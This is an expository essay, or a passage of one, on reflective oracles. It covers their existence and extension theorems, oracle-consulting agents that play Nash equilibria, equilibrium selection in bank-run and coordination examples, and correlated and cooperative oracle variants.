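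With T = 0, no machine has produced any output, so the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claim holds for T steps, and give M one more step. If M halts at once with output 0 or 1, eval(M) equals that output. If M moves to a state N by an ordinary step, its chance of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps equals N's chance within T steps. That chance is at most eval(N), which equals eval(M) at a fixed point.

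If M makes a query and the oracle answers 1 with probability s, M's chance of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps is (1 − s) times N's chance within T steps, plus s times the chance for N′. This is at most (1 − s) × eval(N) + s × eval(N′), which again equals eval(M). The same argument works for coin flips and for the upper bound. The query step requires fresh randomness on each call. If the oracle repeated its earlier answers, the probability of each later answer would depend on the history of the run, and the function query would no longer give that probability.

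As T grows, the two bounds approach P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0). If P(M = 1) is above p, then eval(M) is also above p, and the oracle answers 1 with certainty. If P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, and the oracle answers 0 with certainty. These are the conditions for machines that may run forever, with eval(M) as the crossover value.

The machine that repeats a query until it gets a 1 shows how completion works. If each query returns 1 with probability s, the fixed point requires eval(M) = (1 − s) × eval(M) + s. When s is positive, the only solution is eval(M) = 1, the machine's true output probability. When s is 0, the equation becomes eval(M) = eval(M), so any value satisfies it.

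*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same kind of argument for its own oracle, which answers questions about a single universal predictor. Again, a point is a pair (query, eval), and the proof applies the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. At a fixed point, eval is the predictor that results when machines use the oracle described by query.

### Fixing some answers in advance

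Fallenstein and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. The first states that a reflective oracle exists. The second, more general part states that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, some oracle O′ is reflective on R, meaning that it meets the conditions for every query in R, and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O. The first part is the case where R contains all queries.

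The proof needs only one change. For a query outside R, the map sets query′(M, p) to the probability that O answers 1, regardless of eval. This probability is the same for every old pair, so the permitted sets remain non-empty and convex and the graph remains closed.

The answers that the theorem holds fixed may be false. If O always answers 0 to the liar's query about itself and R leaves that query out, then O′ also answers 0, so the liar always outputs 1 and the answer is false. Even answers that are correct under O may become false under O′. Suppose machine C outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to (D, 0.5), and machine D copies the oracle's answer to (C, 0.5). Let O answer 0 about D, so that C outputs 1, and let all of O's answers about C correctly reflect this. If R contains the queries about D but not those about C, then D still copies the answer 1 about C, so O′ must answer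 1 about D. But then C outputs 0, and the fixed answers about C are wrong.

C's behavior depends on answers that the construction changes. Wyeth and colleagues give a condition that rules out this problem. Let A be a set of machines that query the oracle only about machines in A, whatever answers they receive. Suppose that O is reflective on all queries about machines in A, and let R be the set of all queries about machines outside A. Then O′ gives the same answers as O to every query that a machine in A can make, so these machines behave as before and the old answers about them are still correct. O′ is also reflective on R, so it is reflective on all queries. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

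For example, let B output the oracle's answer to the query (B, 0.5). B can output 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 without contradiction. Since B asks only about itself, the set A can consist of B and the later stages of its run, and each of the three possibilities extends to a complete reflective oracle. The same theorem lets us choose an oracle that produces a particular Nash equilibrium.

The oracle has even more freedom when a machine never stops and makes no queries, because the oracle may complete it differently after every history of earlier bits. Wyeth and colleagues note that, as a result, for any probability distribution over infinite sequences, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it. But no single oracle works for all of them, since there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

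Benya_Fallenstein's earlier version of the theorem lets us fix eval numbers as well as answers in advance. These choices must be compatible with the map, meaning that for every oracle with the chosen values, some permitted new oracle also has them. The resulting oracle is then reflective on all queries. The later version drops this condition and accepts any fixed answers, but its guarantee covers only R.

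### Larger alphabets

When machines can output more than two symbols, Wyeth and colleagues replace the single number eval(M) with probabilities for each symbol that sum to 1. With three symbols, the possible values of eval(M) form a triangle. Each corner assigns all the probability to one symbol, and the center assigns one third to each. For any finite alphabet, the possible values form a simplex, which is compact and convex. The rules for query apply to each symbol separately.

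The main new step is to check that the rules keep eval(M) inside the simplex. If a machine halts with a given symbol, its new value is the corresponding corner. Coin flips and queries produce weighted averages of points in the simplex, which also lie in the simplex because it is convex. The probabilities at the fixed point therefore sum to 1, as the definition of the oracle requires. If some machines output actions and others observations, eval(M) contains one point from each alphabet's simplex, and the rest of the proof is essentially unchanged.

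Benya_Fallenstein's oracle for sequences of bits fits the same pattern. Its eval assigns each machine a probability distribution over infinite sequences, with an additional rule for printing a bit. If M prints a 1 and moves to state N, M's new distribution gives no probability to sequences that start with 0, and gives the string 1 followed by y the probability that N's old distribution gave to y.

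### Existence without a method

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point. Applying the map repeatedly doesn't always lead to one, as the liar's cycle of four pairs shows. Glicksberg's approximate fixed points accumulate around an exact one, but the argument doesn't show how to find it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore call the original argument non-constructive. Leike and colleagues later gave a search algorithm whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, but their proof that the search can always continue relies on the fixed-point theorem for the existence of such an oracle.

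## Why agents that consult the oracle play a Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that treats its opponents as just part of the environment. With a reflective oracle, this agent is a very short program that sends the oracle a single query and takes the answer as its action. When several of these agents share a world, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

### The world as a program

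The environment is a probabilistic oracle machine W, called the world program. It simulates everything that matters, including the agent, and returns a description of what happened. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest imagining a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under fixed rules, with the agent as part of the grid. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first picks a possible world at random, according to the agent's probabilities, and then runs it.

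The agent is a machine A inside W that outputs action 0 or action 1. In an example from the paper, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1. To choose well, the agent has to compare the two outcomes, but W produces only the outcome of the action A takes. The comparison therefore needs another program, the counterfactual world program W_A, which takes an action as input and returns the outcome that would follow if the agent took it. In this example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15.

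Fallenstein and colleagues require W_A to agree with W when its input is the agent's actual action. If A outputs 0, this requirement does not restrict W_A(1), which could return $15 or $1,000. Whoever describes the problem must specify W_A as well as W, and choosing W_A involves a theory of decision.

Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent using this theory judges an act by what it would cause, and disregards what the act is merely evidence for. If the agent is a robot in the automaton, W_A sets the signal leaving the robot's decision-making component to 0 or 1. Everything the signal doesn't influence stays the same, including any machine that has already predicted the robot's action.

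A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an action is the average of u over the random runs of W_A with that action as input. Under causal decision theory, the agent takes the action with the higher expected utility. If the expected utilities are equal, the agent may take either action or choose between them at random.

### Why the agent does not sample the world

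The agent could try to run W_A(0) and W_A(1) many times and compare the averages. This works if the world contains only things like weather and dice. But if it also contains a second agent that decides in the same way, the two agents simulate each other without end.

Using the oracle to estimate the expected utilities by binary search avoids this loop. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent that compares estimates cannot handle ties. If the two expected utilities are equal, the agent cannot tell whether the actions are tied or one is slightly better, however precise its estimates are. If it gives up after a fixed number of steps, it will sometimes take a slightly worse action. Ties matter here because both players are exactly indifferent in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies.

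### An agent that makes one query

The agent can avoid estimating anything by asking only which utility is larger. Let E be a machine that runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each, looks up the two utilities, and outputs 1 with probability

(u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2

and 0 otherwise. The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, so this formula always gives a number between 0 and 1. Equal utilities give 1/2. The agent A then simply returns O(E, 1/2), the oracle's answer to the question whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2.

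In the example, let $20 have utility 1 and $15 have utility 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent gets $20.

The agent's text contains the text of E, and E may run a world that contains other agents, or programs that refer back to A. Kleene's theorem allows this circular reference. The agent makes one oracle call and stops, so any program can run it without entering an endless loop, and E always halts if the rest of the world does.

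Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this agent maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). Write U(1) and U(0) for the expected utilities of the two actions. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) is greater than U(0), and below 1/2 exactly when U(1) is smaller. An oracle that is reflective on (E, 1/2) always answers 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so the agent always takes the better action. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, and both actions are equally good.

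The proof uses only one query. The equivalence would hold even if the oracle answered every other query wrongly, because U(1) and U(0) are the expected utilities in a world that uses that same oracle.

An agent with more than two actions first compares actions 0 and 1, then compares each winner with the next action. This requires a comparison machine for each pair of actions, but only one query per step, so an agent with ten actions makes nine queries. A better action never loses to a worse one, so the last winner has the highest expected utility. The oracle can still produce any mixture of tied actions. For example, to give three tied actions equal chances, it can pick between 0 and 1 with equal probability and then pick 2 over the winner one third of the time.

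### Several agents in one world

Now suppose the world contains n agents, A₁ to Aₙ. The world program F(A₁, …, Aₙ) takes everyone's action and returns the outcome. Player i's counterfactual program Wᵢ(a) runs F with a in place of player i's action and the other players' programs unchanged. Each player i has a utility function uᵢ and a comparison machine Eᵢ, and returns O(Eᵢ, 1/2). Player i still faces a single-agent problem, because the other players are part of the program Wᵢ.

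F also defines an ordinary game. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and player i's payoff is the expected value of uᵢ for the outcome that F returns. Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). Player i takes action 1 with this same probability, so s₁ to sₙ are the players' mixed strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies are a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries.

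Suppose the oracle is reflective on them. The result for a single agent then implies that player i takes an action with positive probability only if that action has the highest expected utility in Wᵢ. Wᵢ contains the other players' real programs, which take action 1 with their real probabilities. Each player therefore plays a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

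For the other direction, suppose the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. If action 1 is strictly better for player i, then sᵢ must be 1, because any chance of taking action 0 would lower the player's payoff. Reflectivity also requires the answer 1, because P(Eᵢ = 1) is above 1/2. If action 0 is strictly better, sᵢ must be 0, as reflectivity requires. If the actions are equally good, reflectivity allows any sᵢ.

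Any game with rational payoffs fits this scheme, since F can output the actions and the utility functions can hold the payoff table. Every reflective oracle therefore yields an equilibrium of every such game. Every equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. To build that oracle, we use the equilibrium probabilities as its answers to the n queries. The machines Eᵢ make no other queries, so these answers determine how often each Eᵢ outputs 1, and we can fill in correct answers about them at all other thresholds. The extension theorem supplies the answers about all remaining machines. If a game has several equilibria, different oracles can therefore lead to different ones.

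### A lopsided Matching Pennies

In this version of Matching Pennies, player 1 still wants to match, but matching on action 1 is worth twice as much as matching on action 0. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 takes 0 | Player 2 takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 takes 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 takes action 1, and y the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 expects y from action 1 and 0.5 × (1 − y) from action 0. Player 2 expects 1 − x from action 1 and x from action 0. Putting these into the formula for the comparison machines gives

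P(E₁ = 1) = 0.25 + 0.75y and P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − x.

If y were above 1/3, P(E₁ = 1) would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always answer 1 and x would be 1. But then P(E₂ = 1) would be 0 and y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/3, x would be 0, so P(E₂ = 1) would be 1 and y would be 1, also a contradiction. So y is exactly 1/3. The oracle therefore randomizes on the query about E₂, which it may do only if P(E₂ = 1) is exactly 1/2, so x is 1/2.

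Both queries give the required values, since P(E₂ = 1) is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and P(E₁ = 1) is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1/2. We can also confirm the second value by tracing E₁, which runs the world twice, once with each action for player 1. Player 2's program makes a new oracle call each time.

| Player 2's action when player 1 takes 1 | Player 2's action when player 1 takes 0 | Chance of this pair | Chance that E₁ then outputs 1 |
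|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.25 |

Weighting the last column by the chances gives 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/2.

All the randomness in the players' behavior comes from the oracle, which has to answer 1 with these probabilities for its answers about both E₁ and E₂ to be correct. The players' programs contain no coin flips, and neither contains the number 1/3. E₁ and E₂ do flip coins, but they appear only as text inside the queries, and nobody runs them when the game is played.

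Doubling the value of one kind of match for player 1 changes player 2's probability but leaves player 1's at 1/2. This is typical of mixed equilibria. Each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs.

### What the theorem assumes

The choice of counterfactual program can change the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let each player get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be defection. Defecting is better by 0.3 if the other player cooperates and by 0.2 if the other defects, so P(Eᵢ = 1) lies between 0.6 and 0.65. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1, and both players defect. This happens even if the players are exact copies, because Wᵢ changes one copy's action without changing the other's.

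If Wᵢ instead changed the actions of both copies together, the comparison would be between 0.2 and 0.7, P(Eᵢ = 1) would be 0.25, and both would cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory for agents that count their own choice as evidence about similar agents. Such agents can cooperate with their copies, and the paper replaces Nash equilibrium with what it calls an embedded equilibrium.

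Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that causal decision theory is the right theory for the games that game theorists usually study, since these games assume that each player's choice is causally independent of the others'. In Harper's example, your first option pays 3 or 0 and your second pays 10 or 2, depending on the other player's move. You are sure that the other player will respond to the first option with the move that gives you 3, and to the second with the move that gives you 2. If you treat your choice as evidence of the other player's move, you take the first option. But the second pays more whatever the other player does, and it is part of the game's only equilibrium. Harper's argument settles which theory fits games with causally independent choices, but not whether two copies of one program are playing such a game.

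The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's source code, since each Eᵢ contains the programs of all the others. If player 1 had an outdated copy of player 2's program, the oracle would correctly answer a question about the wrong program. The case where players must learn each other's strategies requires a different argument.

All players must also use the same oracle. If two players had different reflective oracles and each assumed the other shared its oracle, each would play its part of the equilibrium that its own oracle produces. In Matching Pennies they would still play an equilibrium, because the game has only one. But if two players want to choose the same action and don't care which, one oracle may lead player 1 to choose 0 while the other leads player 2 to choose 1.

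Finally, the oracle's answers to different calls must be independent. In ordinary Matching Pennies, the oracle answers each player's query with a fair coin flip. If its two answers always agreed, each player would still choose heads half the time, but the pennies would match in every round. Player 2 would always lose and could do better by choosing heads every time, so this would not be an equilibrium.

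### Self-ratification

Philosophers had already linked causal decision theory to mixed equilibria through self-ratification. Fallenstein and colleagues cite a discussion of self-ratification by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent accounts for the evidence that it will take that action. Harper writes U_A(B) for the causal expected utility of option B, computed with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it will choose A. Option A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least U_A(B) for every alternative B.

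The standard example is Death in Damascus. A man must spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting him, waits in the city where he expects the man to be. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so the other city looks better and neither choice is ratifiable. Harper shows that flipping a fair coin is ratifiable, provided that Death can predict the man's probabilities but not the result of the flip.

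Harper gives meeting Death a utility of −100 and escaping a utility of 0, and adds 5 for staying in Damascus, whatever happens there. The best mixture is still one half, as it was for player 1 in the lopsided Matching Pennies, but Death's equilibrium probability of waiting in Damascus rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

A coin flip passes this test only narrowly. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, notes that to someone who is going to play the equilibrium mixture, every other mixture looks equally good. The others fail the test only because, if the player were going to use one of them, the evidence would change and something else would look better.

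The oracle has the same effect in the lopsided game. When y is 1/3, player 1 does equally well with any x. The oracle must still answer with x = 1/2, because any other x would require a different answer about player 2. Fallenstein and colleagues say that their conditions place global constraints on mixed strategies that are "similar to self-ratification". One difference is that their agent never treats its own choice as evidence. Instead, the strategies are constrained because the oracle must be right about all machines at once.

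Gibbard also argues that these puzzles arise whenever a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect, such as a gene that influences behavior, even if there is no rational opponent. The oracle agent can face such a puzzle when its opponent is a simple machine. Let Death be a machine with no utility function. It queries the oracle about whether the man stays in Damascus with probability above 1/2, and waits there if the answer is 1. Give the man utility 1 for escaping and 0 for meeting Death, and let action 1 be staying. If Death waits in Damascus with probability d, then P(E = 1) = 1 − d. If the man stayed with probability above 1/2, d would be 1 and he would always leave. If he stayed with probability below 1/2, d would be 0 and he would always stay. He therefore stays with probability exactly 1/2, which requires d to be 1/2 as well.

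### Does the theorem justify Nash equilibrium?

The best argument that equilibrium follows from accurate prediction and causal decision theory starts from the definition of a reflective oracle, which requires only correct answers about programs and mentions no games, players or payoffs. The agents maximize expected utility in a world where their opponents are ordinary programs, and nobody tells them to play an equilibrium or to randomize.

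This also answers a worry of Gibbard's. He imagines two robots that can read each other's programs and play ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game with the same structure as Matching Pennies. If the robots can't randomize, they can't both predict each other in time, and Gibbard concludes that no algorithm is ideally powerful for such machines. With a reflective oracle, each robot can know the other's probabilities exactly and respond optimally.

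The opposing view is that the oracle has equilibrium built into it. The theorem is an equivalence, and its proof does little more than show that answering the query (Eᵢ, 1/2) correctly means making a best response. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem, and Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that equilibria exist. Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to get reflective answers from a game. For a finite set of machines that query only each other, with a limit on the number of calls, they build a game whose equilibria give those answers. On this view, the oracle solves the game and the agents read out the solution. The agents' own reasoning doesn't explain why player 2 should choose action 1 exactly one third of the time, since player 2 is indifferent.

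The second view seems right about the mixing probabilities. Player 2's goals give no reason to prefer 1/3 to 1/2, and the only reason comes from the requirement that the oracle be consistent. But the theorem is still informative. Classical game theory has to assume that players expect each other to play an equilibrium, while here that expectation follows from the more basic condition that each player predicts the others correctly.

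The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* notes that a concept such as Nash equilibrium can be used to advise players or to predict outcomes. The theorem supports the second use for players who can predict each other perfectly, but it offers little advice to anyone else. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium. For example, if your opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock, you might sensibly choose paper instead of randomizing evenly.

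Gibbard suggests that in a mixed equilibrium each player might choose a definite action, with the equilibrium probabilities describing only what the other player believes. On this reading nobody randomizes, so there is no need to explain why an indifferent player should pick one exact mixture. But the reading works only if the players are ignorant of something about each other, and the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues know each other's programs completely.

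## Which fixed point the oracle settles on

The liar machine has only one consistent answer because it does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A machine that does what the oracle predicts can have several consistent answers, and the definition of a reflective oracle allows all of them.

### A run on a bank

Let the machine B output 1 if a bank's depositors all withdraw their money on the same day, and 0 if they don't. The depositors act as a group. They use the query (B, 0.4) to ask the oracle whether a run is more than 40% likely, and they withdraw if the answer is 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then P(B = 1) = x.

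If x, the probability of a run, is above 0.4, the oracle must always answer 1, so a run is certain. If x is below 0.4, the oracle must always answer 0, so no run happens. If x is exactly 0.4, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, and answering 1 with probability 0.4 keeps x at 0.4. The only consistent values of x are therefore 0, 0.4 and 1.

Nothing about the bank favors one of these values. Even if we knew the source code of every machine in the world, we couldn't work out whether the bank will survive, because that also depends on the oracle. How the depositors consult the oracle makes little difference. Suppose two depositors make separate calls, and the bank fails only if both withdraw. Then P(B = 1) = x², and the probability of a run is again 0, 0.4 or 1, although in the middle case the oracle must answer 1 with probability √0.4, about 0.632.

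Adding a comment to B's program text produces another machine, B′, with three possible values of its own. Neither machine queries the oracle about the other, so one oracle can have a run in B and none in B′. We can write infinitely many such copies and choose a value for each one separately, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles.

### A coordination game

In the next game, two players want to choose the same action, and both prefer to meet on action 1.

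| | Player 2 takes 0 | Player 2 takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 takes 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player takes action 1 with probability y, the expected payoff is y for action 1 and 0.5 × (1 − y) for action 0. The comparison machine E therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75y, which equals 1/2 when y is 1/3. The player must take action 1 if y is above 1/3 and action 0 if y is below it, which leaves three equilibria.

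| Each player's probability of action 1 | P(E = 1) | Answer the definition requires | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | either | 1/3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, both players take action 1 with probability 1/9, both take action 0 with probability 4/9, and they take different actions the rest of the time. Each player's expected utility is 1/9 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 1/3, which is less than the 0.5 each would get if both always took action 0, the worse action to coordinate on. Yet both predict each other perfectly and maximize expected utility. Neither could do better by reasoning harder, since both actions have an expected utility of 1/3 against an opponent who takes action 1 a third of the time.

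### From an equilibrium back to an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues construct a reflective oracle for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, so each of these equilibria has one. For the mixed equilibrium, we let the oracle answer 1 with probability 1/3 to each of the players' two queries, (E₁, 1/2) and (E₂, 1/2). Both machines then output 1 with probability 1/2, so these answers are allowed, and the extension theorem extends them to a full reflective oracle.

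The payoffs must be rational because the programs contain them as finite text. The equilibrium probabilities can be irrational because an oracle can answer 1 with any real probability. In some three-player games, every equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

So the theorem about Nash equilibria only moves the problem of choosing between equilibria from the players to the oracle, which, as Wyeth and colleagues put it, "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. Both players get the same fixed point because they share the oracle. Player 1 can find out whether player 2 aims to meet on 0 or on 1 by running a binary search on player 2's program. But neither player can influence the oracle's choice, because a player's counterfactual program changes only that player's action.

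An oracle's fixed point need not be selected by any principle, such as higher payoffs for the players. If we copy the coordination game and add a comment to the copy's text, the same oracle may lead the players to action 1 in the original and action 0 in the copy.

### Distributions over oracles

The bank's three values also show that the set of reflective oracles is not convex. If one oracle makes a run certain and another rules it out, their average gives a run a probability of 0.5, which is inconsistent. In *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, Taylor points out that this makes decision problems hard to analyze, because a small change in a machine can force a large change in the oracle.

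For example, suppose gossip adds to the danger, so that a run happens with probability g + 0.2x. If g is below 0.2, this probability stays below 0.4 and the oracle must answer 0. If g is above 0.4, it must answer 1. Between these values, 0 and 1 are both consistent, and so is one intermediate x, but that x falls from 1 to 0 as g rises. The oracle's answer must therefore jump if we slowly raise g from 0.1 to 0.5.

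Taylor's remedy is to draw a whole oracle at random from a distribution D. Each of these oracles gives every machine one definite answer, and the answers to different machines may be correlated. In a game, player i's machine queries the oracle for the action with the highest expected payoff for player i, given the answers that the other players' machines receive. D is reflective if every answer that can occur is correct under D conditioned on that answer.

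This condition matches correlated equilibrium from game theory. A mediator draws a recommendation for every player from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own, and nobody gains by disobeying. In the coordination game, D could answer 1 to both players half the time and 0 to both the other half. A player who receives 0 can infer that the other also received 0, so action 0 is best. Each player gets 0.75 on average. No ordinary reflective oracle can produce this pattern, because its answers to separate calls are independent.

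Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists and that the set of reflective distributions is convex. Existence follows from applying Kakutani's theorem to distributions whose answers are independent. For convexity, suppose we mix two reflective distributions and condition the mixture on an answer a. If a can occur under both, the result is a weighted average of the two conditioned distributions, and since a has the highest expected value in both, it also has the highest in the average. If a can occur under only one of them, the result is just that distribution conditioned on a. Taylor calls the exact match with correlated equilibria easy to show and does not write it out, but it follows directly from comparing the definitions. It is only a conjecture that an algorithm can find approximately reflective distributions in polynomial time.

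An earlier attempt shows why the conditioning is needed. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop where Taylor and five others also tried distributions over deterministic oracles, but compared each machine's answer with the unconditioned distribution, so players ignore what their own recommendation reveals. In the coordination game, a shared signal that sends both players to action 1 half the time fails this test, because action 0 looks worse against an opponent who takes action 1 half the time. The signal passes only if it picks action 1 with probability 1/3. The participants called the result a "joint Nash equilibrium" and ran out of time before finding the right condition.

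Convexity is useful when the machines vary. Suppose each query depends continuously on some parameters, such as the payoffs of a game, and map each setting of the parameters to the set of all distributions that are reflective for it. These sets are non-empty and convex by Taylor's two theorems. The map also has a closed graph. To see this, take a convergent sequence of parameter settings and reflective distributions. Any answer with positive probability in the limit also has positive probability late in the sequence, where it is correct. Being correct means satisfying finitely many inequalities, and these still hold in the limit. The map therefore meets Kakutani's conditions, and players could in principle use it to reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium they will play. This argument proves that suitable distributions exist but gives no algorithm for computing one.

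The construction covers only finitely many machines, all of which provably halt, and no machine's query may depend on the answer to that same query. This excludes liar machines, but also the bank machine, whose query is about itself. The construction also doesn't choose between equilibria, and there are now more of them than before, because every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium.

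### Removing fragile answers

Game theorists often reduce the number of equilibria by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of slightly altered games in which every action has at least a tiny probability. The participants in the 2015 workshop defined a version for oracles, which adds a small amount of noise to every oracle call and keeps only the oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs. They did not prove anything about this definition.

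Suppose that both players get 1 if both take action 1, and nothing otherwise. Both taking action 0 is then an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. But if noise makes the other player take action 1 even once in a million rounds, action 1 becomes strictly better, so the definition removes this equilibrium. The definition removes nothing in the two main examples. With noise, the bank still has three consistent values, near 0, 0.4 and 1, and the coordination game keeps all three equilibria. The mixed equilibrium remains because both actions already have positive probability there.

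*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives a more developed filter, for an agent that treats its own action as evidence. The agent can take $5 or $10, and compares what it expects conditional on each choice. If it is certain to take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and the question of what happens conditional on taking it has no correct answer. The oracle may answer that taking the $10 leads to something terrible, so the agent takes the $5, as predicted. This is consistent, but it would not be if the agent had any chance of taking the $10.

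The post therefore uses distributions over oracles that answer conditional questions. It constructs the reflective ones from limits of distributions in which every possible oracle has positive probability, so that the conditional questions make sense. It proves that such distributions exist for a finite set of machines that always halt, and that the agent then takes the $10. A later comment describes a failure with three actions. One agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to a second agent, who chooses between 0.5 and 1. The second agent may settle on 0.5 because of a threat that is never carried out. In the nearby distributions, the first agent is more likely to choose 0 when the second would choose 1.

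### Cooperative oracles

Another approach is to look for a reflective oracle whose choices are good for the players. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one player and worse for none. Garrabrant, working with Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Stiennon, described this approach in *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* (2017). Every machine is given a utility function, and a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto-optimal for the machines involved in each computation. In the coordination game, a cooperative oracle would lead both players to choose action 1.

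The machines still follow their own programs, so the oracle only selects between fixed points. Agents that maximize expected utility in the usual causal way defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma under every reflective oracle, including a cooperative one. A cooperative oracle helps only when the programs have a fixed point in which they cooperate. An example is two players who each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability is a fixed point for these players, and the cooperative oracle selects 1.

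*Cooperative Oracles*, the next post in the series, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited. Each player i must have a response map that meets Kakutani's conditions, and i's fair set consists of the outcomes where i's strategy is among i's responses to that outcome. In the post's Prisoner's Dilemma, players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q and receive 2q − p and 2p − q. If neither accepts a lower payoff than the other's, player 1 requires p ≤ q and player 2 requires q ≤ p. Both therefore accept only the outcomes with p = q, where each gets p, and full cooperation is the only Pareto-optimal outcome among these.

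Such players lose something if they disagree about what is fair, but the loss can be small. Suppose each player wants to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give that player 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player accepts an outcome only if the other's shortfall from 0.8 is at least a tenth of its own shortfall from 1.1. The best outcome that both accept then gives each of them 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77, instead of the 1 from full cooperation.

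The post proves that a Pareto-optimal outcome always exists among those that everyone accepts. The set of accepted outcomes is non-empty, by Kakutani's theorem, and compact. We can therefore find the accepted outcomes that are best for player 1, pick from these the ones that are best for player 2, and do the same for each remaining player. If there are several Pareto-optimal outcomes, the choice between them is arbitrary. For instance, if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 accepts anything with p ≤ q, then every value of p is Pareto-optimal.

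A single oracle has to serve all machines at once. For every machine, another has the opposite utility function, so any change that raises one machine's utility lowers another's. Every reflective oracle is therefore Pareto-optimal, and Pareto-optimality can't be used to choose among them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a third player with no actions and the utility −U₁ − U₂ is enough to make the move from defection to cooperation no longer a Pareto improvement.

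*Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* (2017) deals with such spectators by recording who depends on whom. A player depends on those whose actions matter to its utility or its fair set, on those they depend on in turn, and so on. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for player i if three conditions hold:

- Player i is better off.
- Nobody on whom i depends is worse off.
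- Players who don't depend on i act as before.

The prisoners don't depend on the spectator, so its objection no longer counts. The post proves that, with finitely many players, some outcome admits no stratified improvement for anyone. The proof starts with a group of players who depend only on each other, fixes a Pareto-optimal outcome for them, and then treats their actions as constants when handling the next group.

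With infinitely many players this can fail. For example, suppose there is one player for every integer, positive and negative, and each wants a high probability of its own action 1. Each player must use exactly half its predecessor's probability, unless that is 0, in which case it may use any probability. In every permitted outcome, some player and everyone before it have probability 0. That player could switch to 1, and the effect on its successors is ignored because it doesn't depend on them. The post therefore uses "almost" stratified optima and proves that they exist for any number of players. An outcome qualifies if, for each player, it is a limit of outcomes that the player can't improve in this way. This standard is weak, since the outcome where everyone has probability 0 meets it.

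A commenter on the post pointed out a flaw that also affects small games. If the spectator can give an extra 0.0000000001 units of utility to whichever prisoner it chooses, then everybody depends on everybody else, the game is again one of pure conflict, and any p = q counts as optimal. The author agreed and wrote that they had not worked out how to measure degrees of dependence.

### Eliminating outcomes cell by cell

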